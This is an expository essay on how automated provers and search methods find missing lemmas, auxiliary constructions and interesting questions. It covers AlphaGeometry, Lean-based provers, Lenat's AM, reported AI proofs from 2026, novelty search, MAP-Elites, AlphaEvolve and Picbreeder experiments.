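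In *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (2022), Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues gave Boolos's problem to several automated provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None could solve it unaided. The researchers then supplied two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the property that f(x, y) belongs to every such set. With these, the prover E found the necessary lemmas itself and finished in 13.8 seconds. With the two definitions combined into one, it took 0.2 seconds.

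The provers could not invent the definitions, but Benzmüller and colleagues thought these were "less out of the blue than they might seem". When a problem describes a function step by step, it is natural to define the smallest set that the steps can't leave and ask whether the function stays inside it. They proposed this as a general method but had not yet built it into a prover. Cook's variables also come from the common advice to reduce a problem to a smaller one of the same kind.

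The pattern behind a definition is easier to find after someone has thought of the definition. Tseitin's new variables were already well known when *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) reported that "virtually nothing" was known about how to choose them to shorten proofs. It said this was why no program used extended resolution, as far as its authors knew.

The largest reductions in proof length may also be unusual. Boolos built his example to make a point about logic, and Friedman's is about a tower of 2s. Friedman said that finding theorems from familiar mathematics whose proofs grow this much without lemmas was an open issue. So the right lemma might save only a few years of work on an ordinary research problem.

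## How do machines find the missing lemma or construction?

In January 2024 Google DeepMind published AlphaGeometry, a program that proves geometry theorems and adds its own auxiliary points. Its symbolic engine starts with the facts in the problem and applies fixed rules until it can deduce nothing more. If it hasn't reached the goal, a language model proposes a new point, and the engine runs again with that point in the figure.

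Suppose AB = AC in a triangle ABC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The language model might propose D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have matching side lengths, because AB = AC, BD = CD and they share AD. The engine can conclude that their angles match too. Running the engine shows whether D helps, so the language model doesn't have to explain why D is a good choice.

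### Theorems with a point removed

To train the language model, DeepMind needed millions of problems paired with the points that solve them. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how a program generated these by adding random points to figures, letting the engine deduce facts, and tracing each fact back to what its proof needed. Sometimes the proof used a point that the fact itself did not mention. In the example, describing the angles at B and C does not require D, so the program would delete D from the problem and keep it as the point to add.

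DeepMind produced about 100 million theorems this way, and roughly 9 million of them had a missing point. Finding a theorem that needs a given point is much easier than working backwards from the theorem to the point. The model learned to choose points although nobody had written down how. This is a good answer to Dai's worry about heuristics that people can't express, at least in a field where a program can generate true theorems in bulk.

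*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the successor, AlphaGeometry2, solved 84% of the geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the original. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues also extended the language used to state problems for the program, which raised the share it could express from 66% to 88%. AlphaGeometry2 therefore solved about 95% of the problems it could express, and most of its failures came from the limits of the language rather than from the choice of points.

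Another change allowed the engine to give one point two names, which made a new kind of argument possible. Suppose two different lines, a and b, meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a certain circle. A solver can define X′ as a point where a crosses the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Since two different lines meet only once, X and X′ are the same point, so X lies on the circle. The old engine's language model could not have reached this proof by suggesting more points, because people had to change the representation first.

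AlphaGeometry2 also runs several searches at once. When an attempt fails, that search shares any facts it has proved about the original figure, and the other searches can use them without any information about where they came from.

### Points chosen at random

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, did without the language model. They tested their program, HAGeo, on 30 Olympiad problems that other researchers had already used:

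| How the program chose new points | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules tried by AlphaGeometry's developers | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry's language model | 24 |
| At random | 25 |
| HAGeo's rules | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2's language models | 30 |

DeepMind had announced 25 for AlphaGeometry, but Duan and colleagues found a mistake in one of the proofs.

HAGeo calculates an accurate drawing and looks for coincidences. Any two lines that aren't parallel meet somewhere, so their meeting point is usually nothing special. If a third line passes through it, there is probably a reason, and HAGeo treats the point as a candidate to add. It does the same when the midpoint of a segment lies on another line or circle. It also tries a few random points.

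The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry. HAGeo's engine took an average of 1.75 seconds per problem, while AlphaGeometry's took 42.77, so HAGeo could test many more points in the same time. The 30 problems are also easier than most in a larger collection that Duan and colleagues assembled.

A rough calculation shows why random choice can work at all. Ten points, no three on a line, have 45 midpoints. The 45 lines through pairs of points cross at no more than 630 new points, which makes at most 675 candidates of these two kinds. At 1.75 seconds each, one processor could try them all in 20 minutes. Trying every pair of candidates would take between four and five days, and every set of three nearly three years.

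So a solver missing one point hardly needs intuition, but a solver missing three needs luck or guidance. HAGeo's guidance can be stated in one sentence, which counts against the premise that useful heuristics are always impossible to state. The work is also easy to distribute, because each worker can test a different point and report only whether the proof succeeded. But geometry is unusually well suited to this approach, because there are few kinds of construction, a computer can draw the figure, and a trial takes seconds.

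### Lemmas with blank proofs

In most of mathematics a lemma can be any statement, so there is no short list to try. But a prover can state some lemmas in Lean, leave their proofs blank, and have Lean check that the theorem follows from them. This confirms that a decomposition into subquestions is sufficient before any of them is answered.

Suppose the theorem is that n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. The proof could be split into two easy lemmas, that n³ − n is always even and that it is always a multiple of 3. Lean would accept this split because the theorem follows from the lemmas. For the same reason, it would accept a split with the single lemma that n³ − n is always a multiple of 12, although that lemma is false, since 2³ − 2 = 6. It would even accept a lemma that restates the theorem. Someone still has to find out whether the lemmas are true and whether they are easier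 to prove than the theorem.

Provers from 2025 differ in which model writes the lemmas and what happens when one can't be proved. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2, released in April 2025, a large general-purpose model wrote a plan of lemmas with their proofs left blank, and a much smaller model tried to fill them in. A theorem yielded a complete proof only if the smaller model filled every blank, and DeepSeek used these complete proofs to train one model to do both jobs. The final model solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a university mathematics contest.

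When Apple's Hilbert (September 2025) fails to prove a lemma, it splits the lemma into smaller ones, which it can split again. It solved 70% of the problems in PutnamBench. Hilbert also used different models from earlier systems, so recursion may explain only part of the improvement.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover, from July 2025, can start a proof without a plan. Together with a separate geometry program, it proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. On the hardest problems, it writes thousands of conjectures that might be relevant, tries to prove or disprove each one, and stores those it proves. It then attempts the theorem using the most promising of these lemmas, and keeps them if the attempt fails. This is exploration in the ordinary sense, since Seed-Prover writes each conjecture before anyone knows whether the proof will need it. Yet a worker could try to prove or disprove each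 conjecture without seeing the others.

AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that solved three problems at the 2024 Olympiad, explores in a way that would be harder to share. For a difficult problem, a language model writes many variants, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof trains its neural network by practising on these for up to several days. This resembles Stuhlmüller's student, who works through the easier exercises before reaching the middle of the textbook. What AlphaProof learns from a variant may not be a lemma it could write down, so there would be no obvious way to pass it to workers that keep no memory.

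### Why lemmas help even when nobody reuses them

In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022), Jiang and colleagues gave an automated prover proof sketches with gaps to fill, and the share of contest problems it solved rose from 20.9% to 39.3%. An outline can evidently be a great help to a prover that is only good at short steps.

The theory of cuts suggests that lemmas save work because a proof can use them repeatedly. In 2024, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si found that LEGO-Prover, a 2023 system with a library of more than 20,000 lemmas and other results, almost never reused a lemma. Its developers had found that adding these results to the library raised its success rate from 47.1% to 50.4%, but experiments by Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggested that the improvement came mainly from the system's opportunities to correct itself.

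A lemma can help even if a proof uses it only once. Suppose a proof has ten steps and a model gets each right half the time. If Lean checks only complete proofs, the model needs 1,024 attempts on average to get all ten steps right at once. If each step is a separate lemma that Lean can check, the model can keep the steps that work, and it needs about 20 attempts at single steps. This is a strong argument for splitting a proof, but it applies only after somebody has found the ten steps.

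### A program that invented its own concepts

All these provers receive a statement in terms that people have already defined. Douglas Lenat's 1976 Stanford thesis described AM, a program intended to come up with the terms as well. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 heuristics for changing concepts and noticing patterns. AM kept a list of possible tasks, estimated how interesting each would be, and worked on the highest-rated one for a limited time.

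AM reached the idea of number by starting with a test for whether two lists are equal. The test compares the first items, then does the same for the rest of the lists. Random lists almost never pass, so one of AM's heuristics led it to weaken the test. Without the comparison of first items, the test accepts any two lists of the same length. AM could then use one standard list to represent each length, which gave it the counting numbers.

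From there AM reached multiplication and divisors. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, which led AM to numbers with very few divisors, including the primes. AM then conjectured that every number has exactly one factorisation into primes, which is true, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach had proposed in 1742.

In a 1984 article, Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the thesis did not describe the program accurately, because the heuristics in the text were short and general while the code often contained more specific procedures. They were particularly worried about the step from lists to numbers, which relied on machinery that seemed designed for it. If a programmer adds a rule because it leads to numbers, the fact that the program reaches numbers is poor evidence that it discovered them.

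The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown gave another explanation for AM's success. AM represented its concepts as short Lisp programs, which are close to mathematical definitions, so a small change to a program often produced a meaningful concept. Such changes produced meaningful concepts less often as the definitions became longer. Lenat had therefore made an important choice of representation before AM began to search.

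Later programs are better at judging their own suggestions. In 2025 Dong and Ma trained a language model called STP to write conjectures and prove them. The model was rewarded for writing conjectures that it could prove only rarely, which kept the difficulty just within reach. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in a large collection, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier method. The same year, Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to Lenat's larger aim with FERMAT, an environment in which a program can define concepts as well as propose and prove theorems. They used a language model to improve the formula that scores how interesting a concept is, and tested it on elementary number theory and finite fields.

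A good definition is hard to reward because its benefit may come much later. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis recalls that the proof of one of his best theorems took only a few pages of fairly ordinary group theory once the preliminaries were right. A system rewarded only for difficult proofs would have little incentive to look for such preliminaries.

### New ideas or old ones combined?

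The VP ≠ VNP problem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A fast method computes the determinant of larger tables, but Anthropic and OpenAI proved in November 2026 that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

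The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow outlines Anthropic's proof in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The proof adapts Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases, one requiring an argument about matrix rank and the other diagonalization. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in 1891 to show that no list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. If you change the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, the changed digits form a sequence that differs from every one on the list.

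Aaronson calls diagonalization "the oldest trick in the book". His first impression was that both companies' proofs reach it through a highly nontrivial kind of compression. Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, according to a Chinese news report by 张 (2026), *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. These judgements are compatible if the proofs used old ideas in a new way.

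Both proofs also avoid the route that many experts had expected. In a research programme called Geometric Complexity Theory, people who had thought about the problem for years had broken the comparison of permanent and determinant into subquestions in algebraic geometry and representation theory. Neither proof depends on answering those subquestions, and Anthropic's uses almost no algebraic geometry.

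Something similar happened with one of the 372 problems on which OpenAI released results on 6 October. The question is whether an algorithm can always decide if an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications has a solution in fractions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the problem had stayed open because nobody could define the whole numbers within the fractions by a certain kind of formula. OpenAI's model found a proof that doesn't need such a definition. By contrast, its proof that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function introduced a new sieve, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

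Roman Sauer recognised one of his own tricks in the October papers, which is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he writes that the trick appears in solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls the solutions "deeply creative". A model that has read much of the mathematical literature seems good at noticing when an old idea applies, which most people in the tumour experiment failed to do unprompted.

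The local smoothing conjecture concerns how strongly waves can focus. The key to its proof by OpenAI's model was a new auxiliary partial differential equation that the conjecture does not mention, according to the company's announcement as reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). The report describes the equation's role but not how the model came up with it.

The clearest credit to AI for ideas comes from three computer scientists, Khanna, Putterman and Song. They published a faster method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI". They checked and simplified the proof and rewrote it themselves, which required understanding it, so their judgement deserves more weight than a quick reaction to a long list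 of results.

If most of these proofs combine known methods, the search is easier to divide. Workers could each try a different method from a library, although someone would still have to adapt the methods to one another. The October results did not need huge teams. Leech and colleagues estimate that each took the equivalent of about three hours of an ordinary ChatGPT Pro session, though the zeta-function proof probably took far more. But OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and had no result for roughly nine in ten. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the 372 results, so it is hard to know how much direction people gave.

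### Are machines mainly finding counterexamples?

A skeptic of machine insight might suspect that AI systems mostly disprove conjectures, since a single counterexample is enough and a fast computer can test many candidates. To check this, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

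Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the October release, 78 of 372. Most of the results were general proofs, which a program can't obtain by testing cases until one works.

The distinction is also less useful for judging difficulty than it might appear. OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem with an example of a flow that breaks down, but they needed the core, the ring and the pulses to build it. A search through ready-made flows would have been very unlikely to find that combination.

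## When does aiming at the goal lead a search astray?

A proof checker such as Lean shows whether a proof is complete, but not how close a failed attempt came. Many searches have a finer score, such as the speed of the wheel that people improved without understanding how it worked. A score like this could be especially useful to short-lived workers, but only if improving it leads towards the goal.

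Suppose the exit of a maze is 10 metres north of the start. A corridor runs straight towards it but ends at a wall 1 metre short. The correct route first goes south, to a point 18 metres from the exit, and then loops round. If a search ranks robots by how close they finish to the exit, a robot stuck at the end of the corridor ranks first, and one halfway along the correct route may rank below a robot that never moved. A search that keeps only the top robots will discard those on the correct route. Distance to the exit is then a deceptive objective, meaning a measure of progress that leads the search away from the goal as it steadily improves.

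Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers outward, so that they have to push them further in before they can get free. The one-step rule for valuing computations fails in a similar way, because it ignores what a computation makes possible later.

### Breeding robots for novelty

Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative called novelty search on simulated robots. A small neural network steers each robot, with sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the exit. Evolution improves the networks by choosing some robots as parents and making slightly altered copies of them. To choose parents, novelty search ignores the distance to the exit and follows these steps:

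1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record its behaviour, which here means the place where it finishes.
2. Find the k most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of past ones. The robot's novelty is its mean distance from them, (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k)/k.
3. If the novelty is above a threshold, add the behaviour to the archive.
4. Breed from the most novel robots and repeat.
5. Stop when a robot reaches the exit.

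In the maze, Lehman and Stanley measured a robot's novelty as the average squared distance to its k nearest neighbours. With k = 3, a robot in a crowded dead end might have neighbours 1, 1 and 2 metres away, for a novelty of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. A robot that went the other way might have neighbours 10, 11 and 13 metres away, for a novelty of 130. This second robot becomes a parent even if it finished far from the exit. Once several robots have finished there, the place is no longer novel, and the search moves on to others.

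Lehman and Stanley compared this with a search that was identical except that it bred from the robots closest to the exit. In the first two mazes, each run could test up to 250,000 robots:

| Maze | Runs of each search | Solved by novelty search | Solved by aiming at the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40, after 18,274 robots on average | 40, after 56,334 robots on average |
| Hard | 40 | 39, after 35,109 robots on average | 3 |
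| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 |

A search that chose parents at random solved the medium maze in 21 of 40 runs and the hard maze in 4. On the hard maze, then, choosing parents by their distance to the exit was no better than choosing them at random. Novelty search did far better than random choice, which shows that its success was not due to random exploration alone.

The search can succeed without testing every possible network because many different networks finish in the same place. The evolutionary method also starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections, so it tries simple behaviours first.

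Novelty search also did better than rewarding distance at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Rewarding distance favours robots that fall as far forward as they can, which isn't a good start for walking. Over 50 runs, the best walkers averaged 4.04 metres with novelty search and 2.88 metres with the distance reward. The longest walks were 13.7 and 6.8 metres, respectively.

A group could easily share this kind of search. Each person who tests a robot only has to report where it finished, and the archive stores the results so that the workers don't have to remember them. Nobody has to know which finishing places are on the route to the exit.

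### A skull that nobody was looking for

Kenneth Stanley makes the wider claim that the stepping stones to an ambitious result, meaning the intermediate results that make it reachable, seldom resemble it. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a measure of closeness to it can guide the search.

Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, the website that Secretan, Beato and colleagues describe in *Picbreeder*. Visitors saw 15 pictures, each drawn by a small neural network that computes each point's brightness and colour from its position. They picked the ones they liked, and the site then produced altered copies for them to choose from. Anyone could continue from a picture that someone else had published. According to Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, more than 1,000 users evolved almost 10,000 pictures in seven years.

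Stanley was breeding pictures from one that looked like an alien's face. As the pictures changed, the eyes moved down and began to look like the wheels of a car. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) reports that this gave him the idea for novelty search. Another line of pictures went through shapes that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish before it produced a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again, this time on purpose. They used the same kind of network and the same evolutionary method, but a program chose the parents by how closely they matched the target:

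| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The people who evolved the skull needed about 1,100 pictures (74 generations of 15). Each run that aimed at the skull could try 4.5 million (30,000 generations of 150). A better measure of similarity might not have helped, because the early pictures in the eye's history look nothing like an eye and would have scored even worse on a more accurate measure.

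However, nobody on Picbreeder had to produce a skull. The skull is like a lottery winner, in that somebody usually wins but any particular person named in advance almost certainly won't. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the skull appeared only once, and reply that the real achievement is a steady supply of interesting pictures. That is a good reason to explore without a target if any interesting result will do, but it is weaker evidence that someone who needs to prove a particular theorem should stop aiming at it.

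Aiming at the skull can work with a different method, so Woolley and Stanley's failures don't show that every search aimed at it would fail. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) reproduced the skull exactly using gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection in a network to reduce its error. The resulting network was disorganised inside, with separate pieces doing work that a single piece could have done. The evolved network was much tidier, and changing its connections produced more meaningful variations, so it may be a better starting point for further discoveries. Gradient descent also had the finished picture to compare with at every point, while someone looking for an unknown proof has no finished proof to compare with.

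### Keeping more than the best

Later methods reward quality as well as novelty. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, sorts candidates by kind and keeps the best of each. In a maze, a researcher could divide the floor into 100 squares and keep the robot that finished in each square using the least energy. The program picks one of these robots, alters its network slightly and runs the new robot. If the new robot finishes in an empty square, or uses less energy than the one already kept there, the program saves it. Robots that finish in the dead end therefore can't displace a robot that took the longer route.

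Keeping a variety of candidates can also produce better final results. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) cites experiments with walking creatures and soft robots in which methods that do this found a higher-scoring solution than searches that pursued only the highest score. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, note that variety also helps evolution reach known Picbreeder images.

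Go-Explore keeps an archive of promising situations. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) explains that Go-Explore returns to one of these, explores from there, and adds any interesting new situations to the archive. Returning first matters when a situation is hard to reach. Suppose it takes 100 correct moves to get there, and an exploring player makes a random move 5% of the time. If every random move is a mistake, the player has only a 0.6% chance of getting back. Go-Explore avoids this by exploring only after it has returned.

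This approach suits workers who keep no memory, as long as a file can hold everything the next worker needs. A computer game can save its exact state, but the notes in Ought's relay left out much of what earlier participants had understood.

POET generates obstacle courses for simulated walkers, trains a walker on each, and sometimes moves a walker to a different course. It solved courses that walkers could not learn either directly or through a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to the target. This is evidence against the natural approach of preparing for a hard task with easier versions of it, since the useful preparation was sometimes a different kind of course.

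### How much the description gives away

One criticism of novelty search is that it can keep finding new but useless behaviours. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could finish in endless new places outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs. Lehman and Stanley point out that aiming at the exit did no better, but this doesn't make novelty search a good method for open spaces. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) concludes that a search needs some push towards quality when the space has no boundary, or when the measure of variety is unrelated to the behaviour people want.

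Aiming at the goal can fail in complicated mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a search that aimed at the exit never solved either of two very hard mazes. Novelty search, which rewards departures from past behaviour, solved the easier one in 85 of 100 runs and the harder one in 48. Surprise search, which rewards departures from recent trends, solved them in 99 and 67 runs.

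Critics also say that the results depend on how people describe behaviour. Lehman and Stanley tested this on the hard maze:

- They recorded each robot's position 200 times during its run instead of once at the end. This made the space of behaviours vastly larger but did not significantly slow the search.
- They divided the maze into a grid and treated all robots that finished in the same square as alike. Most grids made little difference. The worst had only 16 squares, and the search then needed 117,107 robots on average.
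- They described each robot only by its distance from the exit. Novelty search then solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

The search can therefore work with a description that adds or omits a great deal of detail, but not with one that hides the stepping stones. The last description hides them because it treats a robot in the dead end and one on the right route as the same when they are equally far from the exit.

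A more serious objection is that you must already know the solution to choose how to describe behaviour. A robot's final position is a very good description if the task is to reach a place. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search works best when people have an intuitive way to describe behaviour, and mention a previously proposed general measure of difference for other cases.

Describing a maze as a grid of squares doesn't break the task into subquestions whose answers combine to solve it. We can ask of each square, "Can a robot finish here?" For the exit square, this is the original task, and most of the other squares turn out to be irrelevant. The grid doesn't show which squares matter or in what order.

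*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) comes closer to decomposing the goal explicitly. It divides a maze into regions and counts the reward a robot collects in each region as a separate objective, so the objectives add up to the original score. The program chooses a parent by going through the objectives in random order and keeping only the remaining robots that do best on each. A robot that does well in a neglected region can therefore become a parent even if its total is low. With 16 or 64 objectives, this method did better than MAP-Elites.

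You can divide a maze into 64 regions without knowing the route through it. Unlike splitting binary strings by their first digit, this can reduce the total work, because it prevents robots in the dead end from crowding out all the others. So an uninformed split can sometimes make a search easier, which counts against the premise that a useful split has to follow the structure of the solution.

Someone still has to choose which measurements to divide, because dividing all of them isn't practical. Dividing two measurements into ten steps each gives 100 kinds of candidate, but doing the same with ten measurements gives 10 billion.

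The chessboard with two white corners missing shows how much insight it might take to choose a description. If a program describes each attempt by the number of squares covered, all the attempts with 30 dominoes look alike. If it describes them by the colours of the two squares left over, someone has already had the crucial idea. But it could instead record which two squares are left over, which anyone might think of. Even if the archive held many different pairs, none would include a white square. A person looking through it might notice this, and the description would have helped to produce the insight without already containing it.

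### Archives of programs

Language models can now suggest the changes that evolutionary algorithms used to make at random. AlphaEvolve (Google DeepMind, May 2025) uses language models to rewrite programs, then scores the results and stores them in a database. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the models start from some of the better programs found so far, and the user typically supplies the scoring program.

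The database uses ideas from MAP-Elites and from "island" methods, which let several populations evolve separately. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), it balances a program's score against differences in features such as length and complexity. People can measure these features without understanding the problem, but the features may describe a program poorly, since a long program and a short one can use the same idea.

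The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, applies a similar method to coding agents that rewrite their own code. It keeps an archive of earlier agents and can continue from any of them. Its score on a test of real software repairs rose from 20% to 50%. A version that always continued from the latest agent did worse. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded that lineage.

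Other experiments cast doubt on how much the elaborate archives contribute. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, with a simpler method that showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the simpler method equalled or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. Asking the model for programs without showing it any earlier ones did so on four.

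Changing how a problem was stated mattered much more. For one inequality, where lower numbers are better, all the methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to let the programs search a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. People chose both formulations. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This evidence supports the objection more than the success of novelty search does, because the representation limited what even a good search could find.

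The method of search can still make a difference. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that, with the same budget, an open system with separate populations beat both ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems. By contrast, *The Little Scientist* (2026) tested several designs on one benchmark, and the best programs from the controlled variants all scored between 0.857 and 0.877.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examines 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents to see where the improvements came from. Each run had 100 rounds, but the winning program was typically only four to six generations away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage. A record that includes failures could prevent some of this repetition.

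The most common edits changed numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score. Pelleriti and colleagues took a program from the middle of a run in 15 cases and used a standard method to adjust its settings. In 13 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later "evolution" was therefore routine tuning, which is easy to delegate once someone has the right structure.

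They also gave a model the prompt that had led to each of 36 breakthroughs, ten times per prompt. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but its new programs typically reached about 76% of the original score. A fresh copy of the model with the right written context could therefore recover much of a breakthrough, but not all.

### Asking a model what is interesting

If searching for novelty alone produces useless variety, it might help to select the new results worth keeping. *OMNI* (2023) uses a language model for this. A learning agent can make endless progress on dull variations of one task, so the model uses what the agent can already do to predict which tasks people would find interesting to learn next. The agent then practises tasks that are both interesting and learnable. The model relies on what people have written about worthwhile goals, so nobody has to describe every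 kind of behaviour in advance.

Earle and colleagues tested such judgements by letting AI models take the place of Picbreeder's users. In each of 2,000 sessions, a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a published picture or a random start, bred from it for 20 generations and published one result. The copies had no memory of earlier sessions and shared only the archive, much like short-lived workers adding to a common record. Higher numbers are better in both columns:

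| Who chose the pictures | Visual variety | Resemblance to known objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.612 | 0.080 |
| Gemini | 0.614 | 0.087 |
| Gemini, with a quarter of its choices during breeding made at random | 0.638 | 0.088 |
| Gemini, with 1,000 different personalities | 0.665 | 0.088 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.089 |

Gemini produced more recognisable pictures than random choice, but hardly more variety. It kept returning to the same favourites, a tendency Earle and colleagues call "stubborn favoritism". One line of human pictures went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A comparable line of Gemini's went through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament before reaching a car. Instructing different copies to follow different preferences helped a good deal, but noisy patterns that resembled nothing in particular then made up 10 to 20% of the archive.

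More memory within a session did not reliably help. Copies that could see only the current pictures often published duplicates. Seeing one previous step reduced this, but with ten steps, variety fell again and several runs filled up with almost identical soda cans. Variety recovered with the full history, though those copies were also told to explain what was new about their choice. Short memory seems to limit this kind of exploration less than the copies' shared taste does.

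A judge can also create dead ends. In *Evolution & Foundation* (2026), an artist chose targets such as a chameleon, and Gemini judged the evolving forms. It often steered them towards shapes like sea urchins or ammonites, after which they got no closer to the target.

It is hard to know when to trust a model's judgement of how interesting a mathematical problem is. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared models' judgements with people's. The models that best matched people on human-written problems were not reliably the best match on problems written by a model. Testing a model on familiar problems may therefore reveal little about how well it would judge the unfamiliar ones that a search produces.

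*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) gives counterexamples to the single measures that most current systems use, such as a language model's verdict or the length of a proof relative to its statement. It instead tries to learn from mathematicians' judgements and predict which results they will value before anyone has used them. It also examines how much people agree about which results are interesting. If they often disagree, a search might do better with several judges who have different tastes, like Picbreeder's users.

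## Where do good research questions come from?

A judge of interesting results can only choose among results that somebody has already produced. Researchers also have to discover or formulate questions worth answering, which psychologists call problem finding. People had posed the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before any AI system worked on them, so we can learn little about problem finding from those successes. Factored cognition needs some problem finding at every level, because somebody has to formulate each subquestion. Simon's architect, for example, has to decide what to work out first.

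### Twenty-seven objects on a table

In the mid-1960s the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 male students at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago each make a drawing, a study they describe in *The Creative Vision* (1976). The room had two tables, one covered with 27 objects. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on the empty table and drew them. Nobody told him what the drawing should be about, so he had to set his own problem.

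Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi measured problem finding before each student began to draw. They counted the objects he handled, noted how unusual his choices were compared with the other students', and recorded how closely he explored the objects. Some students only carried a few objects across, while others turned them over, felt their surfaces and tried out their moving parts. During the drawing, the researchers watched for changes of plan, such as rearranging the objects.

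Artists and critics then rated the drawings. Students who had done more problem finding tended to get higher ratings for originality, but the link with craftsmanship was weaker. Several years later, about half the students had left art. Those who had become successful artists tended to be the ones who had explored most, and exploration was still linked to success 18 years after the experiment.

This is weak evidence about cause and effect. A committed student might handle more objects and also persist longer in a difficult career, without one leading to the other. An unusual object can also make a drawing look original, so one of the measures partly overlaps with the rating it is supposed to predict. With 31 people, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.7.

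Still, the students explored through small trials, which a group could divide up. Twenty-seven objects make only 351 pairs, and different workers could set up and photograph every one. But someone would have to look through the photographs and recognize an arrangement worth drawing.

### A toy tank with an unexplained key

David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar studied problem finding in science in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988). They described discovery as a search through two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiments to run, and after a surprising result, the researcher goes back to look for another hypothesis.

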